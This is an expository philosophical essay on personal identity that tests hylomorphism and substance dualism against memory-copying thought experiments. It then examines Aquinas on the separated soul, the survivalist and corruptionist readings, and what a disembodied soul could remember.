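# Hylomorphism, substance dualism and whether a copy of someone's memories could be the same person

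## The question and the families of answers

Hylomorphism and substance dualism are two old theories of what a human being is. According to hylomorphism, a human being consists of matter and a soul that organises the matter into a living, thinking whole. Aristotle originated this theory, and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas adapted it to Christian belief. According to substance dualism, which philosophers usually trace to Plato and Descartes, the soul is an immaterial thing distinct from the body, and a person goes where her soul goes. Both theories are minority positions in philosophy today. They bear on the old question of whether anyone survives death and the newer question of whether a copy of someone's memories could be the same person.

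Suppose technicians record everything a woman can remember and, after she dies, load the record into a machine. The machine can describe her wedding and the smell of her grandmother's kitchen, has her temper, tells her jokes, and says it is her. Is it the same person as the woman who died?

Whether machines can think is a separate question from whether a machine with a copy of someone's memories could be that person. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, distinguishes the claim that a computer could be a person from the claim that one of us could become such a person. He compares this to gods, who could perhaps exist even if no human being could become one. The question about memories remains even if the machine is a thinking person, and it also arises when the memories are put into a living human body. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's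 *Personal Identity* takes from Bernard Williams, Charlie loses all his memories and acquires accurate memories of the life of Guy Fawkes. Either Fawkes has come back to life or Charlie has a new set of memories, and we cannot tell which from the memories alone.

### One thing or two

The puzzle is about numerical identity, the relation that each thing has only to itself. Two things can be exactly alike without being numerically identical. In Olson's example, a replica of the Rosetta Stone might match the original down to the finest atomic structure, but there would still be two stones, one from the second century BC and one from this morning. A person can also change a great deal and still be numerically the same person. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), a woman of 50 may resemble the girl she was at 15 in very few respects, even though they are the same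 person.

Everyday speech uses "the same person" for both relations. "She's not the same person since the stroke" describes a change in character, and it makes sense only if the same woman existed before the stroke and still exists now. The technicians have made the machine like the dead woman, so her daughter wants to know whether her mother still exists or whether somebody new has come into being with her mother's memories.

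The machine's claim to be the dead woman doesn't settle whether it is her. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a duplicating machine has two boxes. You step into one, and the machine reads off your complete physical and mental condition and assembles a perfect duplicate of you in the other. Two people wake up in identical surroundings, each believing for the same reasons that he or she is you, and one of them is wrong. The machine that claims to be the dead woman could be just as sincere and also wrong, or it could be right.

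Logic does settle one thing. Suppose the technicians load the record into two machines. Call the woman *x* and the machines *y* and *z*, and suppose that she is both of them, so that *x* = *y* and *x* = *z*. In the formal version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity*, identity obeys a principle called Leibniz's Law:

*x* = *y* → [φ(*x*) → φ(*y*)]

If *x* and *y* are one thing, whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. Suppose a woman, *x*, is identical to each of two machines, *y* and *z*, that have copies of her memories. She then has the property of being identical to *z*, so *y* must have it too, which would make *y* and *z* the same machine. But they are two machines, which can stand in different rooms and hold different conversations, so the supposition is false. At most one of two copies that exist at once can be the original.

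The proof uses no premise about souls, and it would apply equally to two stones that were each claimed to be the original Rosetta Stone. It doesn't establish whether the woman is *y*, *z* or neither. A philosopher who wants to say that she is present in both rooms has to deny that the rooms hold two persons, because two persons cannot logically be one.

### Not enough, and not possible

In this report, a "copy" is any being that gets a person's memories and character when technicians transfer only information. This definition leaves open whether the copy is the original person, and whether something the technicians could not handle, such as a soul, came along too. The ordinary meaning of "copy" would settle the first question in advance, because it implies "not the original".

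Two claims about copies are easy to confuse. The insufficiency claim is that copying a person's memories is not enough to create that same person. The impossibility claim is that a being made by copying a person's memories could never be that person.

A feature can be insufficient for being you without ruling out that whoever has it is you. A court may rightly take matching fingerprints as evidence that you are the burglar, but having your prints is not enough to be you, since someone else could have prints just like yours. It would still be absurd to conclude that nobody with those prints could be you, because you have them. Similarly, buying a ticket to Vienna is not enough to get you there, but plenty of people who buy one arrive.

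Symbols make the difference easy to see. C(*x*, *y*) means "*y* comes from copying the memories of *x*", and ◇ means "it is possible that".

- Insufficiency: ◇∃*y* (C(*x*, *y*) and *y* ≠ *x*). There could be a copy of her that is not she.
- Impossibility: not ◇∃*y* (C(*x*, *y*) and *y* = *x*). There could not be a copy of her that is she.

The claim that copying is not enough to make the copy the same woman leaves open that some copy could be her. If copying can happen at all, the stronger claim that no copy could be her implies that copying is not enough. Somebody could accept the first claim and reject the second by holding, for instance, that a copy is the woman only when her soul or a piece of her brain goes into it, and that this might happen.

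People may move from the weaker claim to the stronger partly because of a principle most logicians accept, that two distinct things could not have been the same thing. It follows that if this particular machine is not the woman, it never could have been. But the principle doesn't rule out that another machine could be her. The stronger claim is that no being the process could produce would be her, and that needs an argument from what a person is.

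### Matter and form

The word "hylomorphism" joins the Greek words for matter and form, and Aristotle came to the idea by thinking about change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter* (2016) gives the example of Socrates learning the flute, a change in which Socrates persists and gains a skill. When Socrates dies, he cannot be what lasts through the change, so something else must be, and Aristotle's answer is matter. Similarly, when builders turn bricks into a house, the bricks last and acquire the form of a house. A form need not be a shape. A statue may have a human shape, but it lacks the human form, which is whatever it is to be a human being, because it cannot think, perceive, eat or grow. Aristotle identified that form with the rational soul. He held that a corpse is a "body" in name only, much as a painted eye is an eye in name only.

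Aquinas adopted this view. For him, a substantial form is what makes some matter a single thing of its kind, such as a woman rather than a quantity of flesh. He argues that the soul is the form of the body in the section of his *Summa theologiae* that appears online as the Thomistic Institute's *Of the Union of Body and Soul*. His reason is that a thing's form is whatever it primarily acts by, and the soul is what we primarily live, feed, sense, move and understand by. He rejects Plato's view that a man simply is his soul. Each of us, he argues, is aware of being the same one who understands and who senses, and nobody can sense without a body, so the body must be part of the man. He also rejects the idea that the soul merely moves the body, because then Socrates would understand only in the way that a saw does carpentry, as an instrument.

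On this account, the soul seems unable to outlast the body, just as a house's structure cannot outlast its bricks. Aquinas accepts this for plants and animals, which also have souls in this sense, but makes an exception for human beings because he thinks understanding is not the work of any bodily organ. He holds that the human soul continues to exist after the body is gone, with a natural inclination to be united to it again. Survivalists think the person continues to exist too, while corruptionists disagree. More recently, David Oderberg has defended the same position as Aquinas in *Hylemorphic Dualism*, adding that a human being's identity requires union with a body at some time in his or her existence.

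William Hasker (2013), in *The Dialectic of Soul and Body*, is inclined to think that Aquinas uses "form" in two senses, once for the way some matter is configured and once for an immaterial thing, such as the human soul, that can exist without matter. Eleonore Stump, whose exposition Hasker follows, has a reply. For Aquinas, everything that exists is what it is in virtue of a form, including God and the angels, who have no matter. This gives "form" a common meaning, but a very broad one, and readers who find it mysterious that a soul could exist without matter may still find it so.

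### The soul as a thing in its own right

In this debate, a substance is a thing that has properties and is not a property of something else. Aquinas holds that a human being is one substance, with body and soul as its incomplete parts, while substance dualists hold that the soul is a complete substance by itself. In *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, Dean Zimmerman (2005) calls Aquinas a borderline case for this reason, and reserves the word "dualism" for theories on which souls have mental states of their own during this life.

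Richard Swinburne, the best-known living defender of substance dualism, described the differences between his view and Aquinas's as "almost entirely terminological". Skrzypek (2021), in *Not Just a Terminological Difference*, disagrees because the two theories explain thinking in a different order. On Swinburne's theory, I think because my soul thinks, whereas on Aquinas's, the whole human being thinks by means of the soul, just as the whole human being kicks a door by means of a foot.

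Dualists also disagree about what "I" refers to. Pure dualists, such as Joshua Farris, identify the person with the soul and regard the body as something she uses. Composite dualists say that the person is soul and body together, but that only the soul is essential, so she could lose her body and still exist. Alexander Pruss, in a passage that Skrzypek quotes, objects to the pure version that if I am an immaterial soul, my wife has never kissed me. The composite version has a different problem, which is that the soul seems to do the real thinking, and I think only because one of my parts does.

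Swinburne is harder to classify. In *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne (2021) gives the composite version, describing each of us on earth as two distinct substances, with the soul as "the one essential part". In *I am My Soul*, a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he starts from the same two parts but concludes that we are souls. This difference matters little to the dead woman's daughter, because on either version the machine is her mother if and only if it has her mother's soul.

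Some dualists find it hard to believe that the soul depends so little on the brain. In *The Emergent Self*, Hasker proposes emergent dualism, the view that the brain produces the soul, as an alternative to both Descartes and Aquinas. As Zimmerman explains the idea, an organism's nervous system generates a new, nonphysical subject of consciousness once the system is complex enough. That subject relies on the brain for most of its operations and even for its continued existence.

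### Accounts that do without a soul

Most philosophers who write about personal identity today do not appeal to souls, and they disagree about what must persist for the woman to survive.

Psychological-continuity views hold that a later being is the same person as an earlier one if its memories, intentions and traits descend from the earlier person's through a chain of causes, though defenders disagree about which kinds of cause count. Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism and lasts as long as that organism does, whatever happens to its memories. Brain views, which have only a few adherents, hold that each of us is a brain or part of one. Pattern views identify a person with a pattern of organisation or information, which a body could carry first and a computer later, as different printed copies carry the same novel, *Moby-Dick*.

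Most writers on the subject since the early twentieth century have supported some version of psychological continuity, but no majority agrees on the underlying question of what sort of thing we are. It is also not always clear which views count as materialist, since a pattern is not a piece of matter, and Olson treats the pattern view as a way of denying that we are material things.

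## What Aquinas thinks is left of a human being at death

In the Gospel of Luke, a rich man, whom medieval commentators called Dives (Latin for "rich man"), dies and goes to a place of torment. He sees Lazarus, a beggar who used to lie at his gate, standing beside Abraham, and asks Abraham to send Lazarus to cool his tongue with water. When Abraham refuses, Dives asks him to send Lazarus to warn his five brothers. Van Dyke (2014) explains in *I See Dead People* that thirteenth-century theologians generally thought this had happened, though many readers today take it as a parable. Aquinas also thought it had happened, but he took the tongue to be a metaphor, since Dives had no body at the time.

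On Aquinas's account, when Dives dies, his soul stops organising his matter but goes on existing and thinking without a body. At the end of the world, God reunites his soul with matter, and Dives rises again. Aquinas's modern followers mostly agree on this reading, but they disagree about whether Dives himself exists between his death and his resurrection, or only his soul.

### Why the soul can outlast the body

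In part I, question 75 of the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas argues that the human soul, unlike the souls of other living things, does not perish with the body. In article 2 he aims to show that it subsists, meaning that it exists in its own right and not merely as a feature of something else.

1. By understanding, a human being can come to know bodily things of every kind.
2. Whatever knows things of some kind cannot have the nature of that kind itself, because its own nature would get in the way. A feverish man with a bitter coating on his tongue finds that everything tastes bitter.
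3. So the intellect is not a body. Nor does it work through a bodily organ, because the organ's nature would interfere too, as a tinted glass makes the water in it look tinted.
4. So understanding is something the intellect does by itself.
5. Only a thing that exists in its own right can act by itself.
6. So the intellect, which is the human soul, exists in its own right.

In Article 6, Aquinas then argues that such a soul cannot perish. A dog's soul perishes because the dog does, much as a dent disappears when someone melts the bucket. Something that subsists could perish only by breaking down itself, and material things break down by losing their form. The soul cannot break down this way because it is itself a form, existence belongs to a form as such, and nothing can be separated from itself.

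The weakest step is the second. The bitter tongue shows that a quality in a sense organ can hide similar qualities in other things, but not that having any bodily nature at all would block the knowledge of bodies. Eyes are made of flesh and can see flesh, and an encyclopaedia printed on paper can contain an accurate article about paper. Aquinas himself holds that someone who understands what a stone is has the form of a stone in her mind without her mind becoming a stone. If a nature can be present in thought in this way, it is hard to see why the ordinary physical nature of a brain should interfere with it.

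He has a better argument in article 5. When we understand what a stone is, we grasp what it is to be a stone in general, whereas anything that exists in matter is a particular thing in a particular place. He concludes that the understanding cannot exist in matter. One reply is that the printed word "stone" is a particular patch of ink and still applies to every stone. A Thomist can answer that the ink applies to stones only because people use it that way, so its generality comes from their thoughts. Philosophers of mind still dispute whether a brain state could be general without such help, so the argument isn't hopeless, but it is far from a proof.

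The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with Aquinas's view that the whole human being thinks by means of the soul. In article 2 itself he grants that it is more proper to say that a man understands through his soul than that his soul understands. But if Dives does the understanding while he is alive, it isn't clear that his soul ever acts by itself, which Aquinas needs in order to conclude that it could continue to exist without the body.

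Aquinas knew that damage to the body can stop a person from thinking. He explains this by saying that the body supplies the mental images, or phantasms, that the intellect works with, and that these exist only in bodily organs. He holds that a soul without a body instead receives concepts from God or the angels, so it is doubtful how much of his own life the soul of Dives, the rich man in Luke's parable, could recall.

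### "My soul is not I"

Aquinas repeatedly denies that Dives survives as a soul, even though Dives's soul survives and goes on thinking. In article 4 of the same question, he again appeals to sensation to show that a human being is more than a soul. In question 29 he adopts the definition of a person given by Boethius, a sixth-century philosopher, as an individual substance with a rational nature. He says a soul doesn't fit this definition, even when it exists alone, because, like a hand, it is by nature part of a human being.

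Aquinas states his view most bluntly in his commentary on 1 Corinthians 15, Paul's chapter on the resurrection, where he writes, "my soul is not I". He infers that even if my soul attains salvation in another life, it doesn't follow that I do, or that any human being does. Elsewhere he holds that Abraham's soul being alive would not be enough for Abraham to be alive.

Aquinas sometimes writes as though dead people still existed. He reports that the martyr Felix, not "the soul of Felix", appeared to the people of Nola when barbarians besieged the town. Patrick Toner, in *St. Thomas Aquinas on Death and the Separated Soul*, finds an explanation in Aquinas's own work. Discussing Paul's remark about a man who went up to the third heaven, Aquinas says that people sometimes use the word "man" for the soul alone, because it is the nobler part. Similarly, he says that we pray to St Peter by the name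 he had in life because we know him better by it and because it expresses our belief in the resurrection. Van Dyke notes that Aquinas does not say that the name refers to Peter himself.

### Whether Dives still exists

Dives and his soul, then, are not the same thing, but he might still exist after he dies without being identical to his soul. Survivalists hold that the persistence of his soul is enough for him to exist, and corruptionists deny it. Corruptionists take their name from "corruption", Aquinas's word for a thing's passing out of existence. Toner and Turner Nevitt defend corruptionism, and Van Dyke reads Aquinas as a corruptionist, although she thinks this creates problems for his theory. Stump, Oderberg and Christopher Brown are survivalists. Butera, in *Incomplete Persons*, describes the view that the person dies with the body as a fairly common interpretation of Aquinas, which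 Stump set out to challenge.

Stump's central idea is that a thing is not identical to what constitutes it. During life, body and soul together constitute Dives. After death his soul alone constitutes him, though he is still not identical to it. She compares him to an animal reduced to a living brain. Some philosophers, she says, hold that the animal still exists and consists of nothing but the brain, without being identical to it. Van Dyke objects that Eric Olson, whom Stump cites for this idea, says that a severed head on life support *is* the animal. By analogy, Dives would be his soul, which Aquinas denies.

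Toner's case for corruptionism starts from Aquinas's view that death is a change in which a substance stops existing, unlike learning the flute, which Socrates survives. Before Dives dies, he is the only substance that could stop existing, because his body and soul are not additional substances. So Dives stops existing when he dies. Brown replies that a human death is only a change in something that continues to exist. Toner answers with a passage in which Aquinas considers the idea that the soul is in the body as a pilot is in a ship. Aquinas says that death would then not destroy a substance, which he calls "clearly false".

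The most detailed recent reply is by Zoll (2023), in *Why the Dead Have Not Ceased to Exist*. He accepts that the compound of soul and matter ceases to exist, but denies that Dives does. His argument draws on a chapter of the *Summa contra gentiles*, another of Aquinas's major works:

1. Dives gets his existence from his soul, since matter exists only through a form.
2. His soul has an activity that needs no bodily organ, so it keeps the same existence when the body breaks down.
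3. That existence is the existence of a human being.
4. Whatever has the existence of a human being is a human being.
5. So Dives still exists after death.

Zoll adds that the soul keeps its power to form matter into a human body, though it has no matter to form. On his view, everything essential to Dives remains in his soul while it lacks matter.

Toner agrees that the same existence passes from the man to his soul, but thinks the man ceases to exist because he was the compound. The disagreement is therefore over whether whatever has a human being's existence is a human being. Aquinas's remark about Abraham counts against that claim, because on this theory Abraham's soul has Abraham's existence, and Aquinas says that life in the soul isn't enough for Abraham to be alive. Aquinas also says that for living things, to be is to live, which counts against a survivalist reply that Abraham exists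 without being alive. Even Oderberg (2012), who thinks Aquinas was a survivalist, concedes in *Survivalism, Corruptionism, and Mereology* that corruptionists make "a very strong case" about what Aquinas believed.

Another of Zoll's arguments depends less on interpreting Aquinas. If Dives ceases to exist, the resurrection has to bring him back after a gap, and Zoll thinks that nothing utterly destroyed could come back as numerically the same thing. Zoll reports Nevitt's reply that Dives exists potentially in the meantime, but objects that a merely potential Dives could not make the thought "I am Dives" true. That is a fair point about the thought, but a corruptionist already accepts that nobody can think this and be right until the resurrection.

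### Can a person have only one part?

Toner also argues against survivalism on grounds that don't depend on what Aquinas believed. His argument, in *On Hylemorphism and Personal Identity*, uses a principle about parts and wholes. A proper part of a thing is any part of it other than the whole thing. According to the principle of weak supplementation, anything with one proper part must have another that shares nothing with it. In symbols, where "<" means "is a proper part of" and ∃*z* means "there is some *z*":

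*x* < *y* → ∃*z* (*z* < *y* and *z* has no part in common with *x*)

Suppose that Dives still exists after death and that his soul is a proper part of him. He must then, by the principle, have another part that shares nothing with his soul. But his body is gone, and nothing else is left to be that part. So either Dives is his soul, which both sides deny, or he doesn't exist.

Toner finds the principle obvious and thinks Aquinas accepted it. Aquinas says that every whole is greater than its part, and that something composed only of water is simply water. Oderberg replies that the remark about water concerns what things consist of, and that Aquinas was thinking of ordinary material objects when he talked about wholes and parts. Toner admits that his argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his intuition about parts.

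The argument still seems to apply to Stump, even though she says that the soul constitutes the person. Toner points out that she says both body and soul constitute a living person and calls them the person's metaphysical parts, whereas the clay that constitutes a statue is not, on the usual view, a part of the statue. Van Dyke also objects that Stump's view makes it hard to understand how a soul and a person could be two things. Philosophers distinguish a statue from its clay partly because either could exist without the other: the clay would survive being squashed, and the statue could survive having some of its clay replaced. On Stump's view, neither a human soul nor the person it belongs to can exist without the other.

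Oderberg attacks the principle directly. He suspects it appeals to us because we usually think of parts as pieces that take up less space than the whole, so that something must be left over. But the lump of clay in a statue takes up all the statue's space, so if the lump is a part of the statue, the statue has no other part that is free of clay. Yet the statue and the lump are different things, because squashing the statue's nose destroys a part of the statue while all of the lump remains. He thinks the same of a tree that has lost all its branches and a person surgically reduced to a living head.

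The survivalists David Hershenov and Rose Koch-Hershenov had already used the tree example, and Toner had replied that the tree and its trunk both have many parts, such as molecules. Oderberg points out that this reply relies on a weaker principle, that anything with a proper part has at least two that don't overlap. He is right, but a corruptionist needs only the weaker principle. The statue, the tree and the head all satisfy it, but a person whose only part is a soul does not. Oderberg answers that we have no reason to expect a rule learned from material things to hold for immaterial ones. He may be right, but he still has no uncontroversial example of a whole with exactly one part.

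Toner also asks what could make Dives different from his soul when there is nothing to Dives except his soul. Oderberg answers that they have different natures. A soul is by nature a part, and tends to unite with matter to form a complete person, whereas a person is a whole and doesn't tend to become part of anything. Toner thinks listing such differences only restates the problem. Oderberg replies that he only needs to show how person and soul would differ if both existed. He believes the person exists for other reasons, chiefly to do with justice.

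A survivalist could avoid the parthood problem by saying that Dives was an animal during life and became identical to his soul at death. This would be hard for followers of Aquinas to accept, because they usually define a human being as a rational animal. They would have to say that an animal could turn into something that isn't an animal. They would also need the controversial idea that a thing can be identical to an animal at one time and to a soul at another.

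### Who is in agony?

Corruptionists have a problem of their own, which Van Dyke calls the Two-Person Problem. When Dives's soul says "I have five brothers", we can take it to mean that the man whose soul it was had five brothers. But we can't read "I am in agony" the same way, because the man doesn't exist then, so only the soul can be suffering. The soul has thoughts and desires and can refer to itself, so it meets almost every modern standard for being a person. It seems that Dives's soul is a second person, who replaces him at death and is replaced by him at the resurrection.

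Aquinas could reply that a soul is not a person, because it isn't a complete substance. Van Dyke finds this too easy, because even if we don't call the soul a person, something is still thinking and suffering, and it isn't Dives.

She also thinks that the soul's activity threatens the connection between Dives before death and Dives after the resurrection. She once held that the soul could preserve this connection by keeping his mental states, so that the risen man would think and want certain things because the earlier man had. But if the soul has its own thoughts and makes its own choices in the meantime, somebody else will have partly shaped the states it passes on. That worry seems weaker than the puzzle about "I", since people's minds change over the years without breaking the connection with their earlier selves. In ordinary life, however, the same person exists throughout such changes,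 while on the corruptionist view Dives doesn't exist when they happen.

If the soul were dormant after death, as in a deep sleep, there would be no second thinker. But this would be hard to reconcile with purgatory and prayers to the saints. It would also undermine Aquinas's case for the soul's survival, which rests on its having something to do without a body. Van Dyke prefers to say that God reunites the soul with matter at the final judgment, with no interval between death and that reunion. She admits that this means rejecting much of what Aquinas believed, but she thinks his theory as it stands cannot solve the problem.

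Survivalists can say that Dives himself is in agony and thinks this with his soul. Oderberg supports this with Aquinas's comparison that the soul understands only in the way the eye sees. A soul that thought without belonging to a person would be like an eye that saw without belonging to an animal. This is perhaps the best argument for survivalism, because it uses Aquinas's account of thinking in this life. But the comparison makes it harder to see how Aquinas could have proved that the soul acts by itself.

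### Punishment and prayer

Dives is supposed to be suffering for the way he treated Lazarus. If only his soul exists, then one thing is suffering for what another did. Oderberg regards this as a serious difficulty for corruptionists, and he thinks Toner's detailed reply to it fails. A corruptionist can say that the soul was the source of everything Dives chose, so it isn't innocent. Punishing it is more plausible than punishing a thief's hand, since a hand has no will. But Aquinas says that my soul's salvation would not be mine. By the same reasoning, punishing Dives's soul would not be punishing Dives, and complete justice would have to wait until the resurrection.

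Prayer raises a similar problem. Catholics ask the saints for their prayers and pray for their own dead. Hewitt (2022) observes in *Aquinas on the Immortality of the Soul* that it would be serious for them if this practice conflicted with what human beings are. Zoll argues that it makes no sense to ask a saint for help if the saint doesn't exist. Aquinas's remarks about St Peter suggest an answer, since they explain why we may use Peter's name when only his soul is there to pray for us. This is less comforting to somebody praying for her dead mother, who presumably hopes that her mother still exists and can be helped.

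In a 1979 letter on eschatology, the doctrine of death and the last things, the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith affirmed that a spiritual element with consciousness and will survives death, so that the "human self" continues to exist. It called this element the soul. Zoll cites the letter as authority for survivalism, and the wording favours his side, because a surviving self sounds more like somebody than a part of somebody. But the congregation didn't say that the self is a complete human being or a person in Aquinas's sense, so a corruptionist can identify it with the soul. Zoll acknowledges that Toner and Nevitt think their view fits Catholic teaching, though he believes they are mistaken.

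### Positions in between

Robert Pasnau suggests that Dives partly continues to exist after death, since his soul is a part of him. Van Dyke replies that if lightning destroyed half of a tree, we would say that the whole tree exists in a reduced state, not that the tree partly exists. She also notes that, according to Aquinas, my soul's salvation is not mine, because my soul is only a part of me.

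De Haan and Dahm (2020), in *After Survivalism and Corruptionism*, propose that the separated soul is an incomplete person. They begin with Aquinas's principle that actions belong to individual things that exist in their own right, not to the forms through which those things act. Since something is thinking after Dives dies, an individual must be doing the thinking. This individual includes his soul, along with the soul's existence, powers of intellect and will, and acts. It is complete in several respects, because it exists in its own right and performs rational acts through a rational form, but it is incomplete in one, because it lacks the body that human nature requires. De Haan and Dahm conclude that it is a person in a qualified sense, as did the sixteenth-century theologian Cajetan, who called the separated soul a "semi-person".

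Mark Spencer objects that an "incomplete person" may not be a person at all, just as a dead animal is no longer an animal. De Haan and Dahm answer that they have said exactly which conditions the soul meets and which it fails. That is a reasonable defence of the term, and their account of what does the thinking is more careful than most. But they also call the surviving individual "incompletely me", and numerical identity doesn't come in degrees, so this individual either is Dives or is not. Since they hold that the human person ceases to exist at death, they seem closer to the corruptionists on that question.

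In *Survivalism Suitably Modified*, James Dominic Rooney accepts that the human animal ceases to exist, but proposes that after death my soul constitutes my *personality*, and that this is enough for me to say truly that I survive. On this view, "I" can be true of Dives's soul even though the soul is not the same substance as Dives. This would make sense of both things that Dives's soul says about itself, but it separates personal survival from the persistence of the thing that each of us is, so the sufferer would still not be numerically the same thing as the man who ignored Lazarus.

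Survivalists therefore hold that a person exists as long as his soul does, with or without a body. Corruptionists agree that the same soul is necessary but think Dives exists only when his soul is organising matter into a living human being. Neither side makes memory a condition for being the same person. Both would deny that a being who remembered having five brothers was Dives if it lacked his soul. If it had his soul, neither would treat its memories as a reason to deny that it was Dives.

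## What a soul could remember without a brain

When Dives begs for water after his death, Abraham tells him to remember that he received good things in his lifetime, though Dives no longer has a brain. Aquinas thought that remembering a particular event, such as a dinner, requires a bodily organ, so he could not simply assume that a dead man's soul can remember its life. He treats Abraham's command as a difficulty in one part of the *Summa theologiae* and as evidence in another, and both times he relies on a distinction between two kinds of memory.

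### Two kinds of memory

Sense memory stores particular experiences, such as the taste of last night's wine or a man's face. Dogs have it as well as people. In question 79 of the *Summa* (online at New Advent), Aquinas says that sense memory works through an organ and that only the senses grasp a past thing as past. Remembering something as past means placing it at a particular time, and in his theory the senses deal with particular things, while the intellect deals with what they have in common.

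Intellectual memory keeps concepts and knowledge when a person isn't using them, so a geometer who falls asleep doesn't have to learn geometry again in the morning. The Persian philosopher Avicenna held that a concept is in the intellect only while a person is thinking of it, and that she gets it again each time from a higher intellect outside her. Aquinas answered that even matter keeps the forms it receives, so the intellect, which is more stable than matter, should keep its own even better.

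A concept has no date, so it isn't obvious why keeping one should count as memory. Aquinas replies that an act of understanding happens at a time, and that the intellect can understand its own acts. It can therefore know that it has understood something before. Cory (2012), in *Diachronically Unified Consciousness in Augustine and Aquinas*, illustrates this with the Pythagorean theorem. Somebody who remembers learning it may picture the teacher's diagrams on the board, which gives her a sense of how long ago it was. Without the picture, she would still know that she had understood the theorem before, but would have no sense of how long ago. On Cory's reading, the intellect keeps the concept rather than the past act itself, and the concept bears a lasting relation to the intellect that first understood it.

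### What Dives keeps and loses

In *Whether all the powers remain in the soul when separated* (CCEL), Aquinas argues that intellect and will outlast the body because they belong to the soul alone. Sight, imagination and sense memory belong to the living compound of soul and body, so they can't outlast it. They remain in the soul only "virtually", meaning that the soul is still their source. One objection is that Dives, the rich man in Luke's parable, must still have his memory after death, since Abraham tells him to remember his life. Aquinas replies that Abraham means the memory that belongs to the mind.

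In question 89, which appears online as New Advent's *The knowledge of the separated soul*, Aquinas describes what such a soul remembers. What we learn in life is partly in the sense powers, which supply the images we think with, and partly in the intellect. Only the part in the intellect survives death. Dives can still think what he used to think, but without images. Aquinas also holds that a separated soul cannot lose this knowledge, because forgetting happens in the sense powers and false arguments can no longer mislead the soul.

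The soul of the woman whose memories the technicians recorded would know what a wedding is, but it could not recall the music at her own or the smell of her grandmother's kitchen. If she had taught chemistry, her soul would still know the subject but could not remember the classroom. Aquinas's account also seems to imply that if dementia had left her unable to use her chemistry before she died, her soul could use it again afterwards, since the disease would have damaged only her organs.

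Reginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a twentieth-century Dominican, says in *The Separated Soul* that a soul separated from its body has trouble using its knowledge without imagination and sense memory. He compares it to a theologian who can't keep up with new publications in his field but receives illuminations from on high.

### The five brothers

None of this explains how Dives knows that he has five brothers, who are particular men. In the *Disputed Questions on the Soul*, Aquinas says that in this life the intellect reaches particular things indirectly. It starts from a concept, considers its own act of thinking and where the concept came from, and so works back to the images of individuals. This takes imagination and another bodily power, and a soul without a body has neither.

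Aquinas answers that the concepts God gives a separated soul can represent individuals, as the angels' concepts do. Human intellects are the weakest, so they get only confused knowledge from these concepts, and they know only the particular things they are already tied to by earlier knowledge, affection, natural aptitude or God's arrangement. Dives knew his brothers and worries about them, so at least the first two ties apply. He can't know by natural knowledge what they are doing now, but Aquinas thinks he can still care about them, as we pray for the dead without knowing how they are.

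It is doubtful whether this is remembering. Suppose a man with amnesia hears from his sister about the brothers he grew up with. He now knows that he has brothers, and some leftover affection may make him attend to what she says about them, but we wouldn't say that he remembers them. Dives seems to be in much the same position. A defender of Aquinas could answer that the ties come from Dives's own past, so his past partly explains what he knows. But it explains only which people he knows about, since God supplies what he knows about them.

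Scholars also disagree about how good Aquinas thought this knowledge was. Wong (2024) reports in *Aquinas on Separated Souls' Natural Cognition* that Anton Pegis thought Aquinas first credited the separated soul with the full powers of an angel-like mind and later downgraded it, while John Wippel found no radical change. Wong cautiously sides with Pegis because of an early passage where Aquinas says the soul acts more perfectly apart from its perishable body. That passage is hard to reconcile with the *Summa*, where the separated soul's natural knowledge of things is general and indistinct. The later view fits better with Aquinas's belief that the soul is joined to a body for the soul's own good, since a soul that understood better alone would have little reason to be in a body.

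### Whether Dives can do what Abraham asks

The good things that Dives received were presumably clothes, dinners and years of comfort. Intellectual memory can grasp as past only his own acts of understanding, and having these things was not such an act. A Thomist could add his past choices, since the will needs no organ either. Dives could then know that he had understood his duty to the poor and had chosen to ignore it. He would still depend on God to know that the poor man was Lazarus. The theory is consistent with the parable only if "remember" covers what God tells Dives as well as what he has kept.

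Cory argues that intellectual memory counts as memory because, for Aquinas, remembering something requires only recognising it as the object of a past act of knowing, which the intellect can do. She notes that others, including Héctor Salinas, think it is not memory in the strict sense. In *The Problem of Intellective Memory in Aquinas* (2004), Salinas finds the status of memory after death ambiguous.

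Interpreters also differ over how much of a self remains. According to Still (2001), in *Do We Know All after Death*, a disembodied soul has a severely restricted concept of itself and minimal individual self-consciousness, although it probably understands better what a soul is. Eleonore Stump seems to allow it more of a self, writing in *Resurrection and the Separated Soul* that the separated soul of Socrates has the memories of Socrates and not those of Plato. But she specifies in a note that she means intellectual memory, so she and Still may agree about what the soul retains and differ over how much of a self that amounts to. Cory's reading suggests a position in between, in which the soul would recognise itself as the one who had understood these things before but would not recall the life in which it learned them.

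William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English philosopher, thought the soul could remember far more. Brower Toland (2023), in *Ockham on Memory and the Metaphysics of Human Persons*, explains that Ockham gave the intellect a kind of perception of its own, both of outside things and of its own states. It can therefore retain "I saw this" and "I heard that" and recall them after death. On this view, Dives could remember his life without help, as Abraham told him to. But Brower Toland argues that Ockham's theory requires the one who remembers to be the same before and after death. Since the human being ceases to exist at death, the one who remembers must be an immaterial soul, even during life. Aquinas could not accept this, because he holds that "my soul is not I".

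A poor memory doesn't make Dives's punishment unjust. Courts convict drunk drivers who remember nothing of the crash. We may also want an offender to understand what the punishment is for. Dives can understand this if he knows what he owed to the poor and God supplies whatever else he needs to know.

Aquinas also thinks a soul can suffer without sense memory. In the *Disputed Questions*, he rejects the suggestion that souls suffer from an imaginary fire, as people do in nightmares, because a soul without a body has no imagination. He thinks a real fire confines the soul, which suffers because the confinement goes against its will.

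More memories would not settle the dispute between survivalists and corruptionists over whether the sufferer is Dives himself. If his soul is not Dives, even a vivid memory of stepping over Lazarus would not make it the one who stepped over him.

### The same soul without the memories

Aquinas thinks that a soul can remain the same soul after losing most of what we would call the memories of a life. He considers the objection that if souls separated from their bodies understood only through concepts kept from life, a dead child's soul could understand nothing. He accepts the point and answers that God supplies these souls with concepts. If two newborns die before either has learned anything, they have no retained knowledge to distinguish them. On his view there are still two souls, so memory cannot be what makes each of them the soul it is.

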